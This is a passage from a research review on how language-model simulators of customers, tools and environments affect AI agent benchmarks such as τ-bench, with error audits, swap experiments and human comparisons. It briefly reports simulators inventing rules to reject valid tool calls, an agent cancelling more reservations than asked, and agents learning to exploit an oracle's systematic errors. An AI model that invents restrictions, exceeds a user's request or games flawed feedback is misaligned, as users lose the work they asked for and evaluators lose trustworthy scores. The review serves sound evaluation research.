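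Systematic errors also affect some agents more than others, which the overall accuracy of 93.4% for Qwen3-14B doesn't show. Assuming for simplicity that errors on different questions are independent, the model's measured error rates imply that an agent that asks five questions about material gets five correct answers 90% of the time. An agent that asks five about size does so only 44% of the time.

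An agent can learn to rely on a systematic error during training. If an oracle always gave the opposite of the right answer about size, an agent could learn to reverse its answers and get as much information from them as from correct ones. That agent would do well in training but badly with an accurate oracle.

### Mistakes by simulated customers

A simulated customer has no single correct next sentence, so auditors compare its behaviour with its instructions. For τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both customer and agent. The annotators checked whether the customer followed the general guidelines and its own instructions, used its tools correctly and continued the conversation naturally. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete, for example because the customer asked for something that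 contradicted its goal.

| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Harmless errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) |

(The caption of the original table mentions no critical errors in telecom, but the table and the text both give 6%.)

Critical errors limit the score an agent can reach, because even a perfect agent would fail those tasks. GPT-4.1 failed 26% of the retail tasks. If the annotated conversations are typical, the simulated customer's critical errors would account for up to 12 of those 26 percentage points. The figure would be up to 13 of 44 points in the airline domain and up to 6 of 66 in telecom. These are upper limits because the agent might have failed some of those tasks anyway. They also come from small samples.

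Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the mock phone. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer can look it up with a tool instead of making up an answer. The total error rate was 16% in telecom and 40% in retail, a difference too large to be chance. Critical errors occurred in three telecom conversations and six retail ones, which is too few to draw a conclusion from. The researchers also wrote the telecom tasks differently, so the phone may not explain the whole difference.

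Their definition of a critical error leaves out mistakes that help the agent. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-bench to Southeast Asian languages, separately labels user errors that hindered the agent and errors that let it succeed when it shouldn't have. It also marks invented details, such as a zip code that appears nowhere in the customer's instructions. Researchers can easily miss helpful mistakes if they read only the failed conversations.

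*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) attributes each failed τ²-bench conversation to the agent, the user or the test environment. A language model did most of the labelling, and in a late round of checks a researcher corrected one label in 100. When real people played the user, 21% of the failures were the user's fault, so a realistic simulated user would also make some errors. When Llama 3.1 8B played the user, without any special method for making it realistic, the figure was 35%.

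The agents succeeded in 61% of the conversations with people and 40% of those with Llama. After the researchers removed failures caused by the user or the environment, the rates rose to 75% and 53%, so the gap stayed at about 22 points. Discarding the conversations in which the simulator visibly fails does not make the rest equivalent to conversations with people.

### Models that play tools and worlds

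Audits can be stricter when the simulator replaces software, because the right answer is whatever the software would have done. In ToolEmu, an early system of this kind by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2023), a language model plays the tools that an agent calls. Researchers can then look for risky behaviour without building the tools or running the agent on real ones. By 2026, simulated tools had also become common in training. *CM2* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, calls simulation by language models the dominant approach.

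In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested how well GPT-4 simulates text games. They recorded what each possible action did in 31 games, gave GPT-4 the rules, the current state and an action, and asked it to predict the next state. If the player turns on a tap above a cup, for instance, the new state has to show that the tap is on and that the cup is filling with water.

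GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 59.9% of the transitions in which something in the game changed. Its accuracy was up to 77.1% on the direct effects of an action and up to 49.7% on what the environment then did by itself. It did worst on properties that required arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge. Four of the researchers did the same task on five games that were especially hard for GPT-4, and averaged 80% against its 49%.

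Each prediction in this test started from the correct state. In a real simulation, the model would build on its own earlier output, so mistakes would accumulate. Wang and colleagues calculate that at 59.9% accuracy per step, fewer than 1% of ten-step sequences would be entirely correct. *RLVR-World* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on the same data. This raised accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning on examples by 34.7 points where nothing changed, but by only 8.9 points where something did.

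The same weakness appears in newer models. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 400 tool calls from 167 simulated environments. Each model received the database contents, the call and the tool's code, and had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the database. The researchers then ran the code and compared the results with the model's answers.

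The models got the database right 99–100% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10–23% of the time when it changed something. In a larger follow-up with 100 calls for each number of changes, the success rate was 53–81% for one change, 22–39% for two and 1–6% for five. Letting the models reason before answering made little difference.

A single wrong field counts as a failure. Some fields are impossible to predict, such as a timestamp taken from the clock when the program runs, but such fields occur in only 23–28% of the failures with three or more changes. One call, which confirms a one-time passcode, updates five fields, including a timestamp. All seven models got the timestamp wrong, and only Alibaba's Qwen3.5 got the other four right.

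Other failures came from rules the models invented. The program accepted a call that submitted three wildlife sightings. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected the sightings as duplicates made within one minute, although they were more than eleven days apart. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes, including 38.75, which is valid. An agent that received such a reply would treat its call as faulty.

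An agent cannot notice an error if the reply looks right and only the database is wrong. For DeepSeek, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, at least half of the failures with three or more changes were of this kind. For example, an agent could return a rented tool, receive a correct confirmation, and still fail the task because the simulator left the tool listed as rented in its database.

Liu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model for this job. It got the database right in 45.3% of the 400 calls, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven larger models. It did better mainly on calls with one to four changes, and on calls with five it was right only 2% of the time.

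### Training in an inaccurate world

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* that training an agent "does not require perfectly realistic environments", as long as the experience is varied and informative and the agent's actions have sensible consequences. In their system, DreamGym, a language model learns from recorded interactions how an environment responds. After each of the agent's actions, the model looks up similar past cases, reasons about what would happen, and writes the next state and the reward. For a web shop, it writes a clean list of the items on the page, without the underlying code.

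On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, agents trained in DreamGym beat all the alternatives by more than 30%. In environments where ordinary reinforcement learning was possible but took a lot of resources, training on simulated experience alone worked as well. Agents that started in DreamGym and finished in the real environment did over 40% better than agents trained only in the real environment, and used less than a tenth as much real data.

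Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, compared a simulated environment with a real one. They trained two agents from Qwen2.5-7B on office tasks that involve a single application, such as a calendar. The real software responded to one agent. For the other, OpenAI's o4-mini generated the software's responses and decided at the end whether the agent had succeeded. They then tested both agents on tasks that involve several applications.

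The agent trained in the simulation solved 64.7% of the tasks with two applications and 34.5% of those with three, compared with 60.8% and 28.6% for the agent trained with the real software. Li and colleagues suggest that o4-mini's feedback was more useful. Where the real software returned a fixed error message, o4-mini's message gave the reason, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. If so, the less faithful environment would have trained the agent better. However, the percentages fit test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, so the agent trained in the simulation solved only two or three more tasks in each.

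These results don't contradict the low accuracy that Liu and colleagues measured. A training environment only has to be plausible enough for the agent to learn habits that work elsewhere, and a test with real software shows whether it has. That test is missing if the same kind of simulator also produces the final score. In *PhGPO* (2026), a paper on planning long sequences of tool calls, a language model invents the tools' output during both training and evaluation, so the scores don't show how well the agent would handle real tools. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* (2026) describes a training environment in which a language model writes the tasks, plays the user and the tools, and judges the outcome, which makes a test outside the simulation even more important.

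### When code should replace the model

Code is the better choice when a test has to track a changing state, such as bookings, account balances, inventories or phone settings, because code does this reliably and language models fail at it. A language model can still phrase what the customer says about that state. In the telecom domain of τ²-bench, for example, the mock phone is a program, and GPT-4.1 only operates it and talks about it.

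The main argument against code is the effort it takes. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) notes that building a reliable set of coded tools usually requires a lot of manual work, and that people also have to check its quality. Some systems therefore combine code with a model. In *ParaAgent* (2026), fixed rules first check whether the tool exists and the call has the right form. A model trained on about 242,000 real requests and responses then writes the reply, and a cache stores it for reuse.

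*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) points out that a simulated tool may answer the same call differently each time. Its simulator looks up similar past calls before it answers. Storing replies solves the problem, but if the first reply was wrong, the cache turns a random error into a systematic one, so researchers should check stored replies before they reuse them.

An oracle is harder to replace with a fixed answer key when the questions are open-ended. Jiang and colleagues decided against a key because their agents phrase questions freely. They write that the twenty most common questions make up only 10.2% of all questions asked, but the counts in their table add up to 56%. A key to those twenty questions for 454 objects would need 9,080 entries. People could check that many by hand, leaving the model to answer less than half of the questions asked.

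Coded tools need an audit too. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares its coded copies of personal applications with recordings of the real ones. Before each comparison, the researchers recreate the real application's state in the copy, so that a missing user account, for example, doesn't count as a fault in the copy's logic.

The code that decides whether an agent succeeded can also be wrong, as *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) shows for three collections of simulated robot tasks. In one of them, RoboTwin 2.0, the code checks the command sent to the robot's gripper instead of the position of its fingers, so it counts an object as put down as soon as the robot receives the command to let go, even if the gripper still holds the object.

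## Experiments that change only the simulator

An audit finds a simulator's mistakes but doesn't show how much they change an agent's score. A swap experiment measures this directly. Researchers keep the agent, tasks and scoring code the same, and have a different language model play the customer from the same written instructions. If the average scores differ by more than they normally do between reruns, the change of simulator caused the difference.

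### Four customers for one agent

In *Lost in Simulation*, GPT-4o was always the agent. It worked through the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench three times with each of four simulated customers:

| Simulated customer | Developer | Mean success rate (%) | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 67.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | 67.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 75.9 | 3.5 |
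| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Moonshot | 71.3 | 1.9 |

The highest and lowest averages differ by 8.9 points, or about ten tasks. Both come from Anthropic models, so a report that names the simulator's developer but not the specific model leaves out important information.

The four averages have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Some of this is noise, because the score also changes between runs with the same simulator. We can separate the two with variances (squared standard deviations), since independent variances add up:

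variance between simulators ≈ variance of the four averages − (variance between runs) / 3

≈ 16.4 − 7.0 / 3 ≈ 14.1

The 7.0 is the mean of the four run-to-run variances, and we divide it by 3 because each average covers three runs. The square root of 14.1 is about 3.8, so the choice of simulator typically moves this agent's score by about 4 points in either direction. A rerun typically moves it by 2.7 points.

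Noise alone would spread the averages this widely in only a few percent of such experiments, so the effect is probably real, but its size is much less certain. If we treat the four models as a random sample of possible simulators, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of the averages runs from about 2 to 15 points. Much of the spread comes from Sonnet 4.5. Without it, the standard deviation falls to 2.3 points, and noise would produce a spread that wide about one time in eight.

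The researchers caution that that model may have seen τ-bench's tasks in training, since the benchmark has been public since June 2024. A customer model that had learned the expected solutions could give the agent hints. They say they can't easily separate this contamination from greater capability. Sonnet 3.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking also came out after the benchmark, yet the agent scored lower with both, so release dates don't settle the question.

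If Sonnet 4.5 gave away answers, the 75.9% score is too high. If it followed its instructions more reliably, the other scores may be too low, because they include tasks that failed because of the simulated customer's mistakes. The second explanation is plausible, since Barres and colleagues' annotators found critical errors in GPT-4.1's retail conversations. Rerunning the swap on newly written tasks would help to distinguish the two explanations.

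The researchers also noticed that scores varied less with GPT-4o as the customer than with Sonnet 3.7. They suggest that "closer alignment between agent and user LLMs" may make results more stable. Three runs per simulator are too few to show this. If scores varied equally with both customers, one variance would still exceed the other by this much or more in about 23% of experiments. With Kimi-K2-Thinking as the customer, the standard deviation of the scores was only 1.9 points, even though that model comes from a different developer than the agent.

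### Six customers, with and without stage directions

The instructions for τ-bench customers mix facts, such as a booking number, with directions on how to behave, such as being upset or insisting on a refund. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, tested six simulators with the original instructions and again after GPT-4o had removed the directions and kept the facts. The agent was always GPT-4.1. The table gives its success rates in percent on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks:

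| Simulated customer | Airline, original | Airline, facts only | Retail, original | Retail, facts only | Change in retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.0 | 50.0 | 60.5 | 77.2 | +16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 42.0 | 48.0 | 49.1 | 50.9 | +1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 75.4 | 77.2 | +1.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.0 | 54.0 | 64.0 | 69.3 | +5.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0 | 38.0 | 53.5 | 63.2 | +9.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 52.0 | 52.0 | 65.8 | 72.8 | +7.0 |

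The retail scores span 26.3 points with either set of instructions, about three times the range in *Lost in Simulation*. We can estimate the noise from a third condition, in which the researchers gave each simulator the writing habits of real chatbot users and ran the test three times. On average, a simulator's three runs spanned 5.9 points in retail and 8.0 in airline, which correspond to standard deviations of about 3.5 and 4.7 points. These figures somewhat overstate the noise because the writing habits also changed from run to run.

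The six retail scores have a standard deviation of 9 to 10 points, far more than noise would produce. The standard deviation of the airline scores is about 5.5 points, only slightly more than the noise estimate, so the fifty airline tasks are too few to show much about differences between simulators. Two airline runs with GPT-4o as the customer and facts-only instructions scored 42% and 50%. The agent and customer models both came from OpenAI, so sharing a developer didn't keep these results stable.

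The wider retail spread comes mainly from GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-20b, the two customers with the lowest scores. With facts-only instructions, the other four models' scores have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, close to the figure in *Lost in Simulation*. An estimate of the simulator's influence therefore depends heavily on whether it includes small models.

Message length alone doesn't explain the agent's low score with GPT-5-mini as the simulated user. With facts-only instructions, GPT-5-mini wrote 494 characters per message, compared with 122 for GPT-4o, and often used lists. But GPT-5 wrote 382 characters per message and used even more lists, and the agent scored 77.2% with it.

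Zhu and colleagues also show that models respond very differently to the same stage direction. When told to be extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B added sobs and choked-back tears between asterisks, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. With the original instructions, GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters, more than twice their length without the directions, and its use of frustrated words rose from 2.1% to 16.7%. The researchers call this exaggeration Directive Amplification and argue that it makes scores from different simulators incomparable.

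Their data support the conclusion better than the explanation. If exaggerated acting made the tasks harder, the agent should have gained most when the acting directions were removed for the customers that exaggerated most. Instead, it gained 16.7 points with GPT-4o, which had hardly exaggerated, and only 1.8 with GPT-5-mini. The directions may do harm less visibly, for example by leading a customer to insist on something the agent must refuse. GPT-4o's editing may also have made some tasks easier. The agent's score with GPT-4o as the customer rose from fourth of six with the original instructions to a tie for first with facts only.

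For the condition with real writing habits, Zhu and colleagues built profiles from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. A profile might tell the simulator to skip punctuation or write very short messages. Compared with the facts-only instructions, average success fell by 3.2 points on the airline tasks and 3.5 on the retail tasks. Both drops could be due to chance, because the effect ranged from −15.5 to +7.3 points across simulators, which gives each average a standard error of about 3 points. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless treat the drops as confirmation that real communication styles make the tasks harder.

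Individual conversations show how the simulated customer's style can affect the outcome. In one airline task, the facts-only customer named two reservations to cancel and told the agent to leave the other passengers alone. A terse customer asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and it cancelled four. In another task, the customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. A customer with a hesitant, agreeable profile accepted the cancellation at the first attempt.

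The largest drop, 15.5 points, occurred in retail with gpt-oss-20b. The paper attributes this drop to the model ignoring system messages, which makes the profile ineffective. That can't be right, since an ineffective profile would have left the score unchanged.

### The instructions are part of the simulator

Changing only the prompt can make the same model simulate a very different customer. Zhu and colleagues wrote a "Perfect User" profile that told the simulator to be clear, cooperative and decisive. With GPT-5-mini simulating the retail customer, this profile raised the agent's success rate from 50.9% to 71.1%. This 20.2-point gain is more than twice the largest difference between models in *Lost in Simulation*.

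Smaller changes to the prompt have less certain effects. *Lost in Simulation* reports that on a subset of 18 tasks, success fell from 50.0% to 46.7% when the GPT-4o customer was told to use polite words sparingly. With five runs per task, that is 42 successes instead of 45, a difference well within noise. The paper also reports that 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level, defined as the number of successes in five runs, and takes this as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But a task with an even chance of success would change level about three times in four if its five runs were repeated with the same prompt.

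They then gave the customer a name and a city. The agent succeeded in 55.6% of conversations when the customer was from Mumbai, 51.1% when it was from Nairobi and 47.8% when it was from Lagos. The largest gap, 7.8 points, is a little over twice its standard error. The conversations contained no obvious cultural references or changes in dialect, so if the effect is real, its cause is hard to see in the text.

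### Small and large simulators, and a borrowed baseline

The biggest differences appear when the simulators differ most in ability. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training realistic user simulators, tested a GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench with different models playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 82.4–84.4% of tasks with three leading commercial models as the customer (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). With two small Alibaba models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-4B, which have 9 and 4 billion parameters, it succeeded in 48.7% and 47.6%, about 34 to 37 points lower.

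The agent, GPT-5.5, scored within 2 points of the same result with each of the three leading models as simulator, although they came from three developers. One of those models was GPT-5.5 itself, so the agent can't have gained much from talking to its own copy. GPT-4o showed no such advantage in *Lost in Simulation* either, scoring higher with two of the three other simulated customers than with its own copy. These results don't rule out a benefit from sharing a model family, but in these customer-service tasks any benefit was small compared with the effect of a weak simulator.

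Phan and colleagues report that the GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of interactions with real users. Its success rate was about 19 to 21 points higher when the leading models simulated the users, and 15 to 16 points lower when the small Qwen models did. With simulators trained to imitate users, it came within 10.3 points of the rate with real users.

That baseline very probably comes from conversations with a different agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reported the same figure, 63.6%, seven months earlier, from conversations between people and a GPT-5.2 agent. The two papers' other human reference values also match. For agreement between groups of human participants on four aspects of behaviour, the earlier paper gives 87.4, 97.9, 88.0 and 93.5, and *MIMESIS* gives 87.35, 97.94, 88.00 and 93.53. Phan and colleagues also leave out one part of the earlier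 study's index because they lacked the human annotations it requires. This suggests that they reused the earlier human results rather than having people talk to GPT-5.5.

If so, the comparison with people changes the agent as well as the user. GPT-5.5 is the newer model and might do better than GPT-5.2 with real customers too. If it succeeded in 70% of those conversations, the leading simulators would make the tasks only 12 to 14 points too easy, and the small Qwen models would make them 21 to 22 points too hard. A simulator trained to imitate users that brought the agent's score down to exactly 63.6% would then look perfect in the paper's comparison but would be too difficult. The differences between simulators don't depend on the baseline, so this problem doesn't affect them.

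The score also shows why difficulty is a poor measure of realism. A small model can lower the agent's success rate by being vague or impatient, as people are, or by forgetting what it was supposed to ask for. *Sim2Real* tested a GPT-5.2 agent with 31 simulators, including four that other teams had trained to imitate people. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with the human participants, up to 77.8% of the time, and less often with all four specialised ones. The paper attributes the lower rates to the specialised models' trouble following complex role-play instructions rather than to greater realism, since these models also scored fairly low on similarity to human behaviour.

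### Whether the order of agents survives

Each of these comparisons used a single agent, so none can show whether changing the simulator would change how agents rank. *Lost in Simulation* says in its appendix that the study can't assess whether the problem varies with the agent's ability.

The *Sim2Real* study reran five of its simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and ranked them by how closely they resembled people, on an index from 0 to 100. The order stayed the same except that GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, which had been 0.3 points apart, traded places. This suggests that a simulator behaves much the same with a different agent. It doesn't show that two agents would keep their order with a different simulator.

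In one part of the same data, the simulator's effect seems to depend on the agent. The researchers calculated how far the success rates with each simulator were from those with people, averaged over difficulty levels. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the customer, the distance was 33.9 points for the GPT-5.2 agent and only 10.5 for the Gemini agent. For each of the other four simulators, the two agents' distances differed by less than 3 points. Both calculations used the same human results, so GPT-3.5-turbo was probably a much greater obstacle for one agent than for the other. However, the Gemini agent did the tasks only once, and the distances don't show whether a success rate was above or below the human one.

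Phan and colleagues tested three differently trained agents with nine simulators not used in training, and the agents finished in the same order every time, even though their average scores were only a few points apart (26.1, 29.5 and 31.1). But these agents differed only in their training, and agents from different developers may differ more in how they deal with a particular customer. In Jiang and colleagues' oracle swap, which used agents from several developers, some agents changed places, though chance could explain it.

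### Comparing published scores

Published results often lead readers to make comparisons that these experiments cast doubt on. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on automatically generated tasks and raised its τ²-bench score from 40.7% to 79.5%. Switching between two competent simulators is unlikely to explain a gain of 38.8 points. But the researchers also describe the result as competitive with proprietary models, and that claim can depend on a few points. It is reliable only if the same model, with the same instructions, played the customer for every system compared.

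Not all τ²-bench scores meet this condition, because Barres and colleagues' study and *MAD-OPD* used different simulated customers. Even when all agents in a table face the same simulator, the comparison can be unequal. In Barres and colleagues' results, the simulator was GPT-4.1, so the GPT-4.1 agent talked to a copy of itself while every other agent talked to a different model.

If two papers each pick a simulator at random from models like the four in *Lost in Simulation*, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of roughly 5.3 points from the choice of simulator alone, based on the variance estimated above. Two equally good agents could appear 10 points apart. Run-to-run noise adds to this spread, and including small simulators would too.

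Scores depend on the customer simulator's prompt as well as its model. In *Lost in Simulation*, the GPT-4o agent scored 67.8% on the retail tasks with GPT-4o as the customer. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the GPT-4.1 agent faced the same customer model on nearly the same tasks and scored 60.5% with the original instructions and 77.2% with facts only. A reader comparing the two papers could conclude that GPT-4.1 is 7 points worse than GPT-4o or 9 points better, depending on which instructions they pick. A usable report therefore gives the exact version of the simulator, its full prompt and the number of runs.

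*Lost in Simulation* recommends reporting results with several user models, which needn't require more conversations. Suppose a team can afford twelve runs and wants to know an agent's average score across simulators like these four. With the variances from that study, twelve runs with one simulator give a standard error of 3.8 points, nearly all of it from the choice of simulator. Three runs with each of four simulators reduce it to 2.0 points. At the roughly $40 per run that Barres and colleagues paid for τ²-bench, either plan would cost about $480, though the price would depend on the models.

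## Studies that replace the simulator with people

Using several simulators doesn't help if they all differ from people in the same way. To check this, researchers have people play the customer, student or patient, and keep the agent, tasks and scoring the same.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports a study in which people played the customer in all 165 airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Three separate groups each worked through all the tasks, producing 495 conversations with a GPT-5.2 agent. Participants could read the customer's instructions beside the chat window, and they filled in a survey about the agent afterward.

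GPT-5 checked whether the participants had followed their role, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. One researcher labelled 51 conversations by hand and judged 34 of the 36 that GPT-5 had accepted to be good, as well as 6 that it had rejected. The human results therefore come from people who followed their role fairly carefully.

The agent's success rate was 63.6% with these people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 14-point gap is too large to be due to chance, even though 77.8% is the highest of many results.

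### The User-Sim Index

To measure how closely a simulator resembles people, the researchers average six scores into the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 describe the customer's messages. Each combines several measures, which the researchers compute with word lists and search patterns. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

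100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people did in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. ECE, the calibration error, is the difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, calculated for each of five groups of tasks, sorted by difficulty, and then averaged. Eval compares the simulator's survey answers with people's and equals 100 if they are identical.

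| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1: communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| D2: giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| D3: clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| D4: reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| 100 × (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Eval: survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| USI | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

Comparing the groups of participants with one another gives a human score of 92.7, so this is a realistic maximum for a simulator. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 simulators, with 76.0. Communication style and survey answers account for about two thirds of the gap. On success rates, it was within 4 points of the human figure.

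Success rates with Claude Sonnet 3.7 were even closer to those with people. They differed by 8.1 points on average, as much as the groups of people differed among themselves. Its index was still one of the lowest, so the calibration error is a better guide than the index for someone who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed.

The formula also gives heavy weight to rare behaviour, so a difference that a reader would hardly notice can change the score greatly. On one subset of 50 tasks, people asked a clarifying question in 0.8% of their messages. A simulator that never asks one scores 0 on this measure, and one that asks in 1.0% of its messages scores 89.

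More capable models don't reliably make better simulated customers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. OpenAI's models were the exception, with the more capable ones scoring higher.

### How simulated customers behave

In the *Sim2Real* study, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people (14.6% against 7.3% of messages) and more often changed its plan or proposed an alternative (19.1% against 8.4%).

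In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only those, and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added without being asked that it didn't remember the order number. The participant needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three.

GPT-4o also simulated the customers in *Lost in Simulation* and showed similar behavior. The simulated customers used polite words in 39.2% of their messages and asked a question in 18.8%, about twice the human rates of 19.9% and 9.8%. The two studies used different participants and agents, so excessive politeness is probably a stable trait of this simulator.

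According to *Sim2Real*, such habits create an "easy mode" for the agent. This is plausible because an agent that gets all the details at once has less to find out. But the study compares whole simulators with people, so it doesn't show which habit raises the success rate or by how much.

The researchers also tried to correct these habits with a prompt. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back, and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% measured for people on these tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and emotional words became rarer even though the prompt had asked for frustration. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, mostly because of lower scores for error reactions and calibration.

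The calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points, but this measure is unreliable with only 50 tasks. With its normal prompt, GPT-5-mini had an error of 18 points on these tasks and only 10 on the full set. The experiment shows that an obvious list of corrections can fail, but the researchers don't claim that prompting can't work.

Models trained to imitate people have a different problem. The four specialised simulators seemed to have trouble following their role instructions, and *CUEing User Simulators* supports this for one of them, UserLM. On τ²-bench, agents succeeded in 22% of conversations with UserLM, against 61% with people, and UserLM caused 75% of the failures. When failures caused by the user or the test environment were excluded, the rates were 70% with UserLM and 75% with people. These rates are close only because the calculation leaves out most of the failed conversations with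 UserLM.

### When the simulator also rates the agent

In some tests, the simulated user also judges the conversation. To check such judgments, *Sim2Real* had GPT-5.1 complete the survey that participants had filled in about the same conversations. On whether the agent felt human-like (no, partially or yes), GPT-5.1's answers averaged 1.11 steps higher than the participants'. Its overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale, and its answers on willingness to use the agent again were also higher, but it rated task success slightly lower.

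All these conversations had the same agent, so the study can't show whether the inflated ratings would change a ranking.

The participants also disagreed with τ-bench's own check of the final database. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of conversations that failed this check and about 67% of those that passed. The paper concludes that the check misses what users care about.

Some of the disagreement between the survey and the database check comes from customers who reported that they hadn't succeeded because their request was against company policy. Of these conversations, 81% passed the check, as they should if the agent was right to refuse. Participants may also have overlooked mistakes. The chat window showed the agent's tool calls, but someone who asked for a refund and got a friendly confirmation might not have checked them. A real customer would notice later that the agent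 had refunded the wrong item. The survey measures how the conversation felt and the database check measures whether the agent did the right thing, so neither can replace the other.

### Participants in four countries

The human study in *Lost in Simulation*, the paper that also reports the four-simulator swap, used fewer tasks and a more varied group of people. The researchers first ran the retail tasks of τ-bench five times each, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of these 18 tasks with the same GPT-4o agent.

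The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with the US participants. The corresponding figure for the simulator is 50%, because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks from each level. Overall, then, people and simulator were less than 5 points apart. The differences at individual levels were larger, and the calibration error measures them:

ECE = Σ wᵢ |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulator)|, summed over the six levels

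Here sᵢ is the agent's success rate at level i and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. Because the formula uses absolute differences, errors on tasks where the simulator is too easy don't cancel errors on tasks where it is too hard. For US participants the error was 15.1 points.

More than half of the gap between results with the simulator and results with people came from tasks at two levels of simulated success, 0% and 60%. With people, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on the tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and in 39.0% on the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. The paper concludes that simulators understate an agent's success on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderately difficult ones.

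### How much of the gap comes from sorting the tasks

Some of this gap would appear even if people behaved exactly like the simulator. The researchers compared people with the same five runs that they had used to sort the tasks. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, the probability that it fails five times in a row is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

A task with a true success rate of 20% for both simulated and human users has a one-in-three chance of failing all five simulator runs and ending up in the 0% group, where people will appear to do 20 points better than the simulator. Similarly, the 100% group contains tasks that succeeded in all five runs by luck, and people will appear to do worse on them. *Lost in Simulation* does report that simulators overestimate success on easy tasks for participants outside the United States.

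We can estimate the size of this effect by assuming that the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Tasks that succeeded in k of five runs then have an average true rate of (k + 1)/7. This average is 14% for the hardest group, so sorting accounts for about 14 of the 30.8 points. It is 57% for the group at 60%, so sorting accounts for about 3 of the 21 points.

The remaining gaps of 17 and 18 points may be real, but each is only about two standard errors, mainly because each group has just three tasks. Under the same assumption, the calibration error would be about 11 points even if the simulator were equivalent to people. It would be lower if most tasks nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

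Sorting the tasks by the first five runs and comparing people with a second set of five would have solved the problem. Most tasks changed groups in the rerun with a less polite customer, which shows how unstable the sorting was. *Sim2Real* largely avoids the problem by sorting tasks by their average success rate over all 31 simulators, so a lucky run with one simulator has little effect.

### Dialect, age and country

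*Lost in Simulation* also compares groups of participants. Most had about 40 people:

| Participants | Age | Success rate (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2 | 11.3 |
| US, Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 35–54 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
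| US, African American Vernacular English | 55+ | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
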